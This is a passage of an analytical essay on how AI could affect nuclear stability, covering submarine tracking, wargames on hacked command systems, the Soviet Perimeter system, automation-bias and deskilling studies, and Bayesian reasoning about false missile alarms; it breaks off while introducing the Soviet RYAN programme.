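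Navies could place sensors in narrow passages such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Horowitz also mentions a US Office of Naval Research project that collected ocean data and tried to train software to track better than people do. But a sensor in a passage shows only that a submarine has gone by. If the submarine then sails at ten kilometres an hour for a day, it could be anywhere within 240 kilometres of the passage, an area of about 180,000 square kilometres. Covering that area would take about 2,300 sensors, each able to hear the submarine from five kilometres away. These figures are again illustrative, but they show why Horowitz thinks the number of sensors needed is a serious obstacle, even for tracking British and Chinese submarines that have to pass through known chokepoints.

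An underwater drone could follow the submarine instead. It would have to run quietly for long periods despite its small size and limited power, and communicating under water is difficult. Better software cannot remove these limits, which depend on batteries, electronics and physics. Klare and Liang add that detecting submarines by laser or by disturbances in the magnetic field is still an immature technology. Submarine crews can also change their routes, and Vaddi expects navies to use AI to avoid detection.

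McGuire's argument works well as a warning to planners, because submarines ordered now have to stay hidden for decades. Horowitz and Vaddi seem more convincing about the next few years, because Horowitz identifies specific problems that an attacker has not solved, while McGuire relies mainly on general progress in detection. Horowitz concedes that the risk would increase if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. But an attacker that missed a single submarine could face devastating retaliation.

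States will probably keep searching for each other's nuclear forces even if none of them wants a first strike. Vaddi explained that the United States prefers its rivals to have secure retaliatory forces, but would want to be able to find those forces if a nuclear war began. It would therefore be reluctant to give up better detection. A rival cannot reliably tell this precaution from preparation for an attack.

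### When belief is enough

A state can start to fear for its missiles before anyone can destroy them. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that automation might enable better counterforce, but would more likely "be seen to enable" it. Conversely, a real breakthrough in tracking missiles would not start the feedback loop if their owner never learned of it.

American policy gives rivals some reason for suspicion. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machist* describes "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop missiles before they take off by using cyberattacks, sabotage or strikes on launchers. The term appeared in a 2014 memo between the US Army and Navy chiefs. In 2019, a Pentagon review made attacks on missiles before launch part of its approach to missile defence. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that Russia and China would not accept that these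 capabilities were defensive.

The article also covers Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for AI in strategic decision-making. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and 25,000 of them were accurate. That 78 percent success rate would be far too low for a disarming strike, but foreign planners cannot check whether American software does better against their own missiles. John Shanahan, a former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, considers it especially destabilising for AI to monitor other states' nuclear forces continuously, because this could erode those states' confidence. The United States could not easily reassure them without revealing what its systems can do.

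Hacking creates a similar gap between what is possible and what people fear. Lindsay (2020) writes that the difficulty of gaining covert control over nuclear command systems from a distance "cannot be overstated". Yet attempts can still cause confusion and miscalculation in a crisis. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, argue that such attacks can make war more likely when nuclear states are testing each other's resolve. A hacker's access may disappear at any moment, so the attacker has a reason to use it early, together with other forces. The access also works only while it remains secret, so the attacker cannot use it to frighten the victim into backing down.

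### What players did with a hacked command system

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame to test how people act on such beliefs. It involved 580 players in 115 teams at military colleges, universities and other venues in several countries. About 71 percent of the players were American, and 16 percent said they had nuclear expertise. Each team acted as the cabinet of a state in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region and claims the territory. In the second, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

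The teams received different intelligence about the two states' NC3 networks. Some had a cyber exploit, a secret way into the neighbour's NC3 that would probably stop the neighbour from launching for an unknown length of time. Others learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. Some teams had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and a control group had neither. Schneider and colleagues described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical words, with the same uncertainties.

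| Share of teams | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used nuclear weapons, first scenario | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| Used the exploit they had, second scenario | 82% | 92% | – | – |

Vulnerability alone did not push teams into a first strike. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said it made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Exploits made teams more aggressive. In the second scenario, 39 of the 43 teams that planned counterforce attacks included a cyberattack on the neighbour's NC3, and 19 combined it with other forms of attack. A little over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans, though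 nothing in the game suggested that they had one.

Many of the vulnerable teams did take other risks, such as passing launch authority down the chain of command or turning to automation. One team told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to inform the neighbour. Schneider and colleagues illustrate these choices with quotations but do not report how often teams made them, so the size of this effect is unclear.

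Only nine of the 97 teams that played the second scenario used nuclear weapons, so the difference between 21 and 11 percent depends on a few teams' decisions. All nine had an exploit, which is harder to attribute to chance because only about half the teams had one. Schneider and colleagues also made the exploit more powerful than a real one was likely to be. The teams had no live opponent, so the game could not test whether one side's precautions led the other to take more.

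The restraint may not carry over to missiles that an enemy can find. Some players held back because they doubted that their own weapons would work, but a government that fears for its launchers and trusts its communications can still fire, and has a reason to do so early. Even so, the confident side of a rivalry may deserve as much attention as the frightened one, because in the wargames overconfidence in a new way to disarm the neighbour led to more aggressive plans than fear of being disarmed did.

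### Launch on warning, delegation and Perimeter

Launch on warning can discourage a deliberate attack because knowing where the defender's missiles were is of little use if they will be gone before the attacker's warheads arrive. In the numerical example, the harm to the attacker from striking first might rise from 30 back to 60. But a false warning could lead to a real launch, and a rival cannot remove that danger by behaving peacefully. Klare and Liang expect that if one state showed it could destroy launchers with drone swarms, others might respond by putting more warheads on missiles that can be launched on warning.

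Delegation protects against an attack that kills the leadership, but it gives more people the ability to start a war. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to counter the same threat. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, someone first had to turn the system on. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to check for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no active link to the leaders, it treated them as dead and passed control to an official in a protected bunker.

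Horowitz's 2026 account differs in several details. In the version he thinks most sources support, Perimeter first notified the Soviet General Staff and waited for a response. If none came, it transferred authority to local commanders and fired communication rockets that sent out the launch order. This version makes it less clear how much choice anyone still had. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

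Perimeter could have made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who expects retaliation to follow even after his death can wait when a warning is doubtful. The system also needed evidence of a nuclear explosion, so a satellite error alone should not have activated it. But a cyberattack that cut off the leadership would meet one of the conditions for transferring authority, so an intruder trying to prevent a launch could make one more likely.

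McGuire doubts that rivalry was the main reason Russia built Perimeter. He told ChinaTalk that Russia automated because it did not trust its people to use the weapons, whereas the United States is confident that its officers would obey an order. Schwartz and Horowitz note that some scholars proposed an American equivalent in 2019, but McGuire says only Russia has such a system. Perimeter is therefore weak evidence that when one state automates, its rivals copy it.

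### Which states would accept the risk

Horowitz argues that insecure states are the most tempted by risky automation. If he is right, governments with less confidence in their second-strike forces should be more likely to use AI dangerously. He says the coming years will provide better evidence.

Horowitz predicts that the United States will continue to rely on older, more analogue processes for nuclear warning and response. He finds some support in the reluctance of senior officials to automate. In 2016, Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said he wanted a crew on the B-21 bomber because he liked having a person in the loop. Horowitz expects Russia to take more risks, as its interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers suggests, and the same reasoning applies to North Korea and perhaps Pakistan.

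Russia is an imperfect test of the theory. Horowitz connects its interest in uncrewed weapons to its perceived conventional weakness, which could make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. A state can see itself as weak in conventional forces and still be confident in its second strike. Another possible explanation is that Russia distrusts its own officers, which is how McGuire explains Perimeter. North Korea has both a vulnerable force and an autocratic ruler, so it would be hard to tell from its behaviour which mattered more.

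North Korea's fear of attack is visible in its 2022 nuclear law. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) cites the law, which threatens pre-emption if a fatal attack on important strategic targets is "judged to be on the horizon". The quoted passage does not mention AI, but it shows why a mistaken belief about American or South Korean tracking could be dangerous even if North Korea never automates anything.

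Under Horowitz's theory, the United States could lose some of the confidence that now favours caution if AI makes submarines easier to find, or if admirals merely come to believe it will. He warns that insecure states may also be less willing to agree to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, because they see more value in automatic responses. It would then be hardest to get agreement from the states most likely to need such a rule.

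### Whether AI buys time

AI could also slow the loop by giving leaders more time to think. Horowitz argues that recognizing a launch sooner could recover some of the time that faster missiles take away. Leaders could then deliberate more easily and would be less likely to react hastily to a false warning. Vaddi makes a similar case for faster intelligence analysis, since even a few minutes matter to a president.

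AI can save little time on satellite detection, which is already almost immediate, and it cannot make a missile visible to ground radar before the missile rises above the horizon. Most of the savings would have to come from assessing the data and briefing the president faster. If AI saved three minutes there, and a rival then moved its missile submarines closer and cut the flight time from 30 minutes to 20, the president would have seven minutes less than before. Using the software in place of radar confirmation could save more time, but it would remove an independent check.

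Horowitz also describes how AI could reduce decision time, by speeding up conventional war so much that leaders fear defeat, or their own deaths, before they can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. That fear could encourage launch on warning and predelegation. Faster analysis might therefore give a president a few more minutes after a missile launch, but a faster war might take away hours before it.

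Better launch detection also helps little against some threats that AI creates. A drone near a mobile launcher does not produce the bright heat of a ballistic missile, and a hacker may leave no visible warning. Klare and Liang worry that soldiers could mistake reconnaissance drones for armed ones. If a drone is close enough to strike within a minute, a launch-on-warning plan is of little use, and the state that owns the launchers may prefer to disperse them or delegate authority before any attack begins.

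AI may help more in the days before a possible launch. According to The New Republic, Rhombus officials told Politico that their software had helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear preparations. The company was describing its own product, but the benefit is plausible. Officials who have days to check an alarming report can do more with better information than a president who has only minutes.

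Horowitz's argument shows that AI could give leaders more time, but not that they would use it to wait. A government prepared to absorb an attack and retaliate later can use the extra minutes to check a warning. A government that insists on launching before impact still faces that deadline, and its commanders may use the extra minutes to prepare more strike options.

### Survivable forces as a brake

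Forces that can survive an attack remove much of the reason to rush. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling wrote that the United States needed forces that did not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm. The earlier numerical example shows how strong this effect can be. If better protection raises the cost of striking first to somewhere between 70 and 110, fear shrinks even when both sides begin by believing that an attack is certain. A state would then strike only if its cost were below 100, so the estimated chance of an attack falls from 1 to 0.75, then to 0.125 in the next round and to zero in the one after.

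Schelling pointed out in *The strategy of conflict* that a limit on missiles should take into account how many would survive a first strike. A very low limit could leave both sides with forces small enough to destroy, as the difference between 12 and 50 launchers suggests. Contrary to the usual argument for disarmament, a higher limit could be safer, although it would also leave more weapons available if deterrence failed.

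Command networks need to survive as well. Schneider and colleagues recommend spreading command functions across more places, with more routes between them. An attacker would then be less certain that hacking the network would work, and uncertainty encouraged restraint in the team's wargames. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* explains that networks with many small centres and alternative routes withstand damage well but are less efficient and more expensive than networks with a few large hubs. AI that merges all warning data in one centre could save time but also give an attacker a more valuable target.

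Poorer states may not be able to afford the quiet submarines, extra launchers and duplicate networks that richer states can buy. Horowitz suggests that uncrewed nuclear platforms could help states with small arsenals, because the platforms might stay in the air or at sea for months. A state that owned them would have less reason to fear a disarming strike, but it would have to trust a nuclear weapon with no crew on board.

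## How reliance on automated advice deepens

Reliance on software can deepen inside a single warning centre, even if no rival does anything. Officers have little reason to check a system that is nearly always right. The less they check it, the less practice they get in reading the raw data. Eventually their judgement may become worse than the system's, which gives them a sensible reason to rely on it even more.

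The loop starts with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other good evidence contradicts it. This leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, as when a missile-warning crew overlooks a real launch that the software filtered out as noise. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong instruction or warning without checking other information, or despite seeing information that contradicts it, as when the crew passes on a false attack warning while its other sensors show nothing.

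### Experiments with an imperfect aid

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in the late 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how 80 students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and gauges. Whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the correct button. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

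The students faced 100 events over eight sessions of about eight minutes each. The aid stayed silent for six of the events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
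| Events missed, of the 6 where the aid was silent | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Aviation Today (2000) gives the same errors as percentages. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 percent for students without it. Students with the aid also followed about 65 percent of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

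Even so, the aid improved the total score. Students with the aid got about eleven more of the 88 ordinary events right and about six fewer of the other twelve. But if a mistake on one of the twelve is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on an ordinary event, the aid does more harm than good. In nuclear warning, the ratio could be far higher, because a crew that reports an attack that isn't happening causes much more trouble than one that mislabels a routine rocket test.

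The students thought the aid announced about 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent, so overrating it doesn't explain why they followed it. People can apparently doubt a machine and still follow its advice. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the cockpit display showed a false message about an engine fire. Before the flight, researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, yet they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

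Nuclear warning crews have some protection from such errors, because their procedures call for confirmation from a second type of sensor. This helps most with errors of commission, where an alarm prompts the check. If software has discarded a real signal, the crew has no alarm to confirm until radar picks up the missile.

### From trust to lost skill

Good experimental evidence supports the first link in the loop, in which people check a system less as it becomes more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Improving a warning system could therefore make people less likely to catch its remaining errors.

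A more accurate system may be safer overall even if the crew checks it less. Suppose a system makes six errors in 100 reports and the crew catches half, so three get through. If engineers cut the errors to two and the crew stops checking, two get through. But if engineers cut the errors to four and the crew catches one in ten, 3.6 get through on average, more than the original three.

Less checking can then reduce both skill and staffing. Officers who seldom interpret raw sensor data get out of practice, and newcomers may never learn how. Horowitz warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that countries with complete trust in early-warning algorithms might employ fewer watch officers or remove them from the process. If they were removed, nobody would be there to question a false warning the way Stanislav Petrov did in the Soviet Union in 1983. Staff cuts are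 harder to reverse than a lapse in attention, because replacements need time to gain experience.

If the remaining staff have become worse at the job, the software looks better to managers by comparison, even if it has not improved. Managers then have grounds to rely on it more, which completes the feedback loop. No study has followed one group of people through the whole loop, so it is unknown how strongly the loop reinforces itself.

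Few commanders would notice a crew getting worse at catching software errors, because serious errors are rare. If software handles 10,000 reports a year and gets ten wrong, a crew that catches nine of the errors ends the year with 9,999 correct reports, while a crew that catches only one ends it with 9,991.

Dangerous errors may be much rarer than that. Suppose one occurs every two years and the crew's chance of catching it has fallen from 90 to 50 percent. The crew still has an even chance of catching the next one and seeming as good as ever. It has a one in eight chance of catching the next three, which would hide the decline for at least six years. A year without an attack or a false alarm is no evidence of skill, though people may easily take it for a success.

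Interviewing the crew afterwards may not reveal the problem either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave airline pilots simulated flights with automation failures and found that pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An officer could sincerely report that she had checked the other evidence when she had not.

### What happened to experienced doctors

The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. AI software can help the doctor by marking suspicious spots on the video.

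*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years in the job. After the software arrived, the date of the examination determined whether it was on or off. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after.

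Marcin Romańczyk called the result a surprise, according to Rogelberg (2025) in *Fortune*, and suspected that overreliance was part of the cause.

These figures can illustrate how lost skill makes software look better. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Doctors who started at 28.4 percent would then reach about 36.5 percent with AI. If their unaided rate later fell to 22.4 percent while their rate with AI stayed the same, the apparent benefit of AI would grow from 8 to 14 points even though the software had not improved. This calculation combines results from different groups of doctors, so it is only an example.

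The Polish study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so another change in those months may explain the lower detection rate. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower, but the number of advanced adenomas found, which are more dangerous, did not change. The study also covered only three months of AI use, so the doctors may have become less attentive without losing any skill.

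Okumura and colleagues in Japan reached the opposite conclusion in a study of more than 4,700 matched examinations over three years, described in the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). Doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. Those with high initial detection rates improved, with and without the software, while those with low rates stayed about the same. The study took place at a single centre and its team included developers of the software, so it doesn't settle the question, but three years of results suggest that loss of skill is not inevitable.

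Both studies concern people who get plenty of feedback. These doctors find adenomas in about a quarter of patients, and a laboratory can confirm what they removed. A missile-warning officer may never see a real attack in her career, so a decline in her judgement could last longer before anyone noticed. But her job involves procedures and simulated attacks more than hours of searching live video. The Polish result makes it plausible that even veterans can get worse within months, but it cannot show how fast a warning crew would decline, or whether it would at all.

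### Who follows a wrong algorithm

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether knowledge of AI affects how people use its advice in a military task. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples represented urban adults in Russia and China and the whole adult population in the other seven countries.

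Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random.

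Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn relate this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People with the least background showed some algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it.

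But changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. A person who rarely changes answers may have good judgement or just be stubborn. Horowitz and Kahn do report that among people with little confidence in their own ability, those with more AI background used the advice more accurately. The upper end of the curve is also uncertain, because three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

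In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the survey group. When the comparison covered only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, AI background and practice performance, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the survey group.

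The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6 percent with one still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust matched the system's reliability more closely than the public's did.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4 percent of rounds for the cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. These figures are hard to interpret. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it probably includes rounds in which the advice matched a person's first answer. Someone who was right from the start and kept that answer may therefore count as having rejected correct advice.

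The difference in following wrong advice is large, but training may not explain it. The cadets took the survey three years after the public did, when young people had more experience with AI, and they had chosen a military career. They also did better at the task during practice, although the adjusted comparison accounts for this.

For a missile-warning crew, the West Point result is encouraging about errors of commission, since it suggests that future officers do not simply obey an algorithm. The experiment did not test errors of omission. It also did not test the loop, because the survey took about twelve minutes and the cadets had no chance to get used to a system that had been right for years.

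Neither study reveals much about heads of state, who do not identify aircraft under time pressure and usually receive advice after several other people have handled it. The nine-country results give some reason to worry about a leader who knows just enough about AI to feel confident. But a leader who lacks technical knowledge might also be suspicious of the software, and the experiments cannot show which tendency would be stronger in a crisis.

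### The Patriot shootdowns

Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show that overreliance is not always one operator's fault. In March, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. But they also describe a "complicated cascade" of machine and human failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In its summary of the Tornado accident, Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than on identifying false alarms.

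An operator who had never practised spotting false alarms, in a unit that left the automated settings on by default, could make the wrong decision without any unusual faith in machines. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if procedures call for soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies with the organisation rather than the operator. Warning individual operators about automation bias would then do little good unless commanders also changed the procedures and training.

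The second fatal error came within two weeks of the first, even though the first should have been a strong reason to check the system more carefully. In a nuclear crisis, a government might have only minutes to learn from a first mistake.

### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Horowitz argues that trust in a new technology often goes through three stages. The first is early overconfidence, when automation bias is most dangerous. The second is a trust gap after disappointments or accidents, when people think the technology is worse than it is, even as it improves. The third is what he calls calibration, when expectations and performance eventually come closer together as people gain knowledge and experience.

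As an example of a trust gap, Horowitz cites a survey in which soldiers who call for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones, even when both had the same capabilities. He presents the three stages as a simplified model and notes that some products, such as DVD players, never went through a period of hype.

The model explains why the risk could fall over time, but crews may find it especially hard to calibrate their trust in nuclear warning software because they, like its developers, have no real attacks to learn from. A major software update could also make some of the crews' experience out of date.

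Knowing how reliable an aid is may not be enough to stop people from following its mistakes. The students in Skitka's study underestimated their aid's reliability and still followed its wrong instructions. An officer's skill may also decline until she is right to think the software is better than she is. Her trust would then be well calibrated, but that would not make her better at catching its errors.

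Distrust can act as a balancing loop. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people lose trust in a system after it fails, even if it is normally very reliable. Officers who have just seen an error are likely to check the system more often and regain some practice. Horowitz suggests that slightly too much distrust could be useful in missile-attack detection, to guard against automation bias.

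Alarm fatigue can also reduce reliance on a system. People who hear many false alarms start responding more slowly, or not at all. If a crew receives 50 false alarms for every real one and ignores them all, it will be right 98 percent of the time but miss every real problem. Managers may then make the system less sensitive, which reduces false alarms but can also filter out a real one.

A country with survivable nuclear forces could still retaliate after missing a true warning, though its leaders would have less time to reach shelter. A country that relies on launch on warning could lose much of its nuclear force.

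Distrust can also make people more aggressive if it leads them to reject correct information that would have reassured them. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A warning crew that distrusted its software might similarly ignore a correct finding that a suspected missile was harmless. Horowitz also worries that distrust could stop people from using AI to detect false warnings.

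Distrust is an unreliable check on reliance on automated advice because it usually starts only after something has gone wrong. It may also lead officers to ignore the software without making them any better at judging the evidence themselves.

### Would a leader defer to a machine?

Many people doubt that political leaders would ever let AI influence a nuclear decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that leaders would not hand the decision to AI or blindly follow its advice against their own judgement. Politicians are usually self-confident, and they would not let AI choose even a Supreme Court nominee. Voters would punish a leader who proposed trusting AI with nuclear war, since only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time.

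According to the article, authoritarian rulers will probably be even more reluctant to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

A president's self-confidence, like the wish to control escalation, protects more against handing the decision to AI and less against AI's indirect influence. An analyst might use AI to summarise intelligence, an officer might shorten the summary for a briefing, and a planner might use another program to rank the strike options. The president would still choose freely, but perhaps without knowing that AI had shaped the briefing and the options.

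Involving several people may give a false sense of safety. If three officials judge the original evidence separately and each has a 50 percent chance of noticing an error, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they all rely on the same AI summary and the error can't be detected from it, all three will miss it every time.

AI Frontiers also describes how leaders under time pressure tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear. Some of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban Missile Crisis came in its early days, and a leader with only minutes to decide would have less opportunity to reject a bad first proposal. The people who prepare the first list of options, and the software they use, could therefore influence the outcome more than the leader realises.

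Human advisers also leave out doubts and favour certain options, but AI could make this problem worse if several offices use the same software and share its blind spots. The objection about confident leaders gives good reason to expect a president to reject advice he dislikes, but less reason to expect him to question advice that agrees with what he already believes.

### Training, drills and independent judgement

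Training can reduce automation bias, but the kind of training matters. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. One group learned that they could check the automated aid, another learned that they must check it, and a third learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. The third group followed 2.6 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 for the first group and 3.3 for the second. But the third group was no better than the others at noticing events the aid missed.

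Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did displaying "Verify" on the screen beside each instruction. This is discouraging for nuclear forces, which often rely on two people to prevent mistakes. Military crews might do better because they train much longer than the students did and know their partners better, but two people who watch the same screen can easily become less attentive together.

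Making people feel accountable may not be easy either. Mosier and colleagues told pilots that they would be held accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. They may have been more careful to begin with, so the result does not show that a commander could produce the same attitude in others.

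The Polish study suggests that manual drills, in which a crew works without the software, may not be enough to preserve skill. After the doctors began using AI, they still performed nearly half of their examinations without it, but their unaided detection rate fell. Early-warning crews would probably also need regular feedback on their performance and exercises in which the software made realistic mistakes. To address errors of omission, which Skitka's training left unchanged, instructors could remove a real track from the display and see whether anyone noticed.

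Independent judgement may be the best safeguard against errors of commission. An officer could record her own assessment of the sensor data before seeing the software's conclusion. Participants in the aircraft experiments gave a first answer before seeing the advice, and they followed wrong advice much less often than Skitka's students. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but seeing the evidence before the advice may partly explain the difference.

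A second assessment takes time, which is scarce once a missile may be in the air. A separate team could work in parallel without the software, using data that the software had not filtered. That team would be expensive, and in most years its assessments would match the software's almost every time. Budget officials could easily conclude that the team was unnecessary.

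## How false alarms and machine-made intelligence compound

A false alarm does little harm if people soon recognise it, but it becomes more dangerous if it changes how they read later warnings. After a scare, a government may ask its spies for more signs of attack and set its sensors to react to weaker signals. Both steps produce more alarming reports, which seem to justify the scare. Software can add to this loop when one program's mistake enters a database and other programs use it as if it were correct.

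### How much an alarm proves

Bayes' rule is a formula for how far a piece of evidence should change the estimated chance of an event. For a missile warning, it is

P(attack, given an alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)q).

Here p is the base rate, the chance of an attack before the alarm; d is the chance that the system detects a real attack; and q is the chance that it raises an alarm when there is no attack.

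As an invented example, suppose an attack begins in one hour out of a million, and a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks but raises a false alarm in one peaceful hour out of 10,000. In 100 million hours there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, so any given alarm has about a 1 percent chance of being real.

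A second sensor with the same detection and false-alarm rates, but which fails for unrelated reasons, would confirm 98 of the 99 detected attacks and only one of the 10,000 false alarms. If both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real is about 99 percent. But if the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, it confirms 5,000 of them, and the chance is only about 2 percent.

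| Evidence (invented numbers) | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|
| One alarm, base rate of one in a million | 1% |
| Two alarms from independent sensors | 99% |
| Two alarms, second sensor repeats 1 in 100 of the first one's false alarms | 50% |
| Two alarms, second sensor repeats half of them | 2% |
| One alarm, base rate of one in 1,000 | 91% |

Even a slight overlap between the sensors' failures removes most of the benefit of a second sensor. If a crisis leads officers to believe that the chance of an attack in the next hour is one in 1,000, a single alarm raises that chance to 91 percent (last row), although the sensor is no better than before.

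### Three ways for an error to grow

The simplest mistake is to count the same evidence twice. If two sensors share half their false alarms, an officer who thinks they are independent will believe an attack is 99 percent likely when the correct figure is 2 percent. AI makes this mistake easier to make because two models from different companies may look like separate sources even though they were trained on the same images or compare their detections with the same list of known missile sites.

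An earlier false report can also raise the base rate that people assume. Suppose a report of war preparations leads leaders to think that the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in 10,000, when it is still one in a million. When the next alarm sounds, they will put the chance of an attack at 50 percent instead of 1 percent. Their worry is reasonable while the report might be true, but they make a mistake if they stay just as worried after it turns out to be false, or if they never learn that it was.

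Fear can also change the alarm threshold, the strength of signal at which a system reports an attack. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. In decision theory, an alarm is worth raising when

L > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed attack),

where L is how many times more likely the signal is during an attack than without one. If the base rate rises from one in a million to one in 1,000, the L required for an alarm falls about a thousandfold. A frightened government therefore has a sound reason to make its system more sensitive, provided the danger really has grown.

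Suppose the government lowers the alarm threshold, raising detection from 99 to 99.9 percent and false alarms from one in 10,000 hours to one in 1,000. It will get about nine false alarms a year instead of one. During the crisis, with a base rate of one in 1,000, an alarm means about a 50 percent chance of attack. An officer who doesn't know about the new setting will still read it as 91 percent. If the extra alarms make leaders more afraid, they may lower the threshold again.

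### RYAN and the war scare of 1983

The closest historical case is RYAN, a Soviet intelligence programme named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced it at a KGB conference in May 1981. He believed the new Reagan administration was preparing for nuclear war and ordered the KGB to work with Soviet military intelligence to find the preparations.

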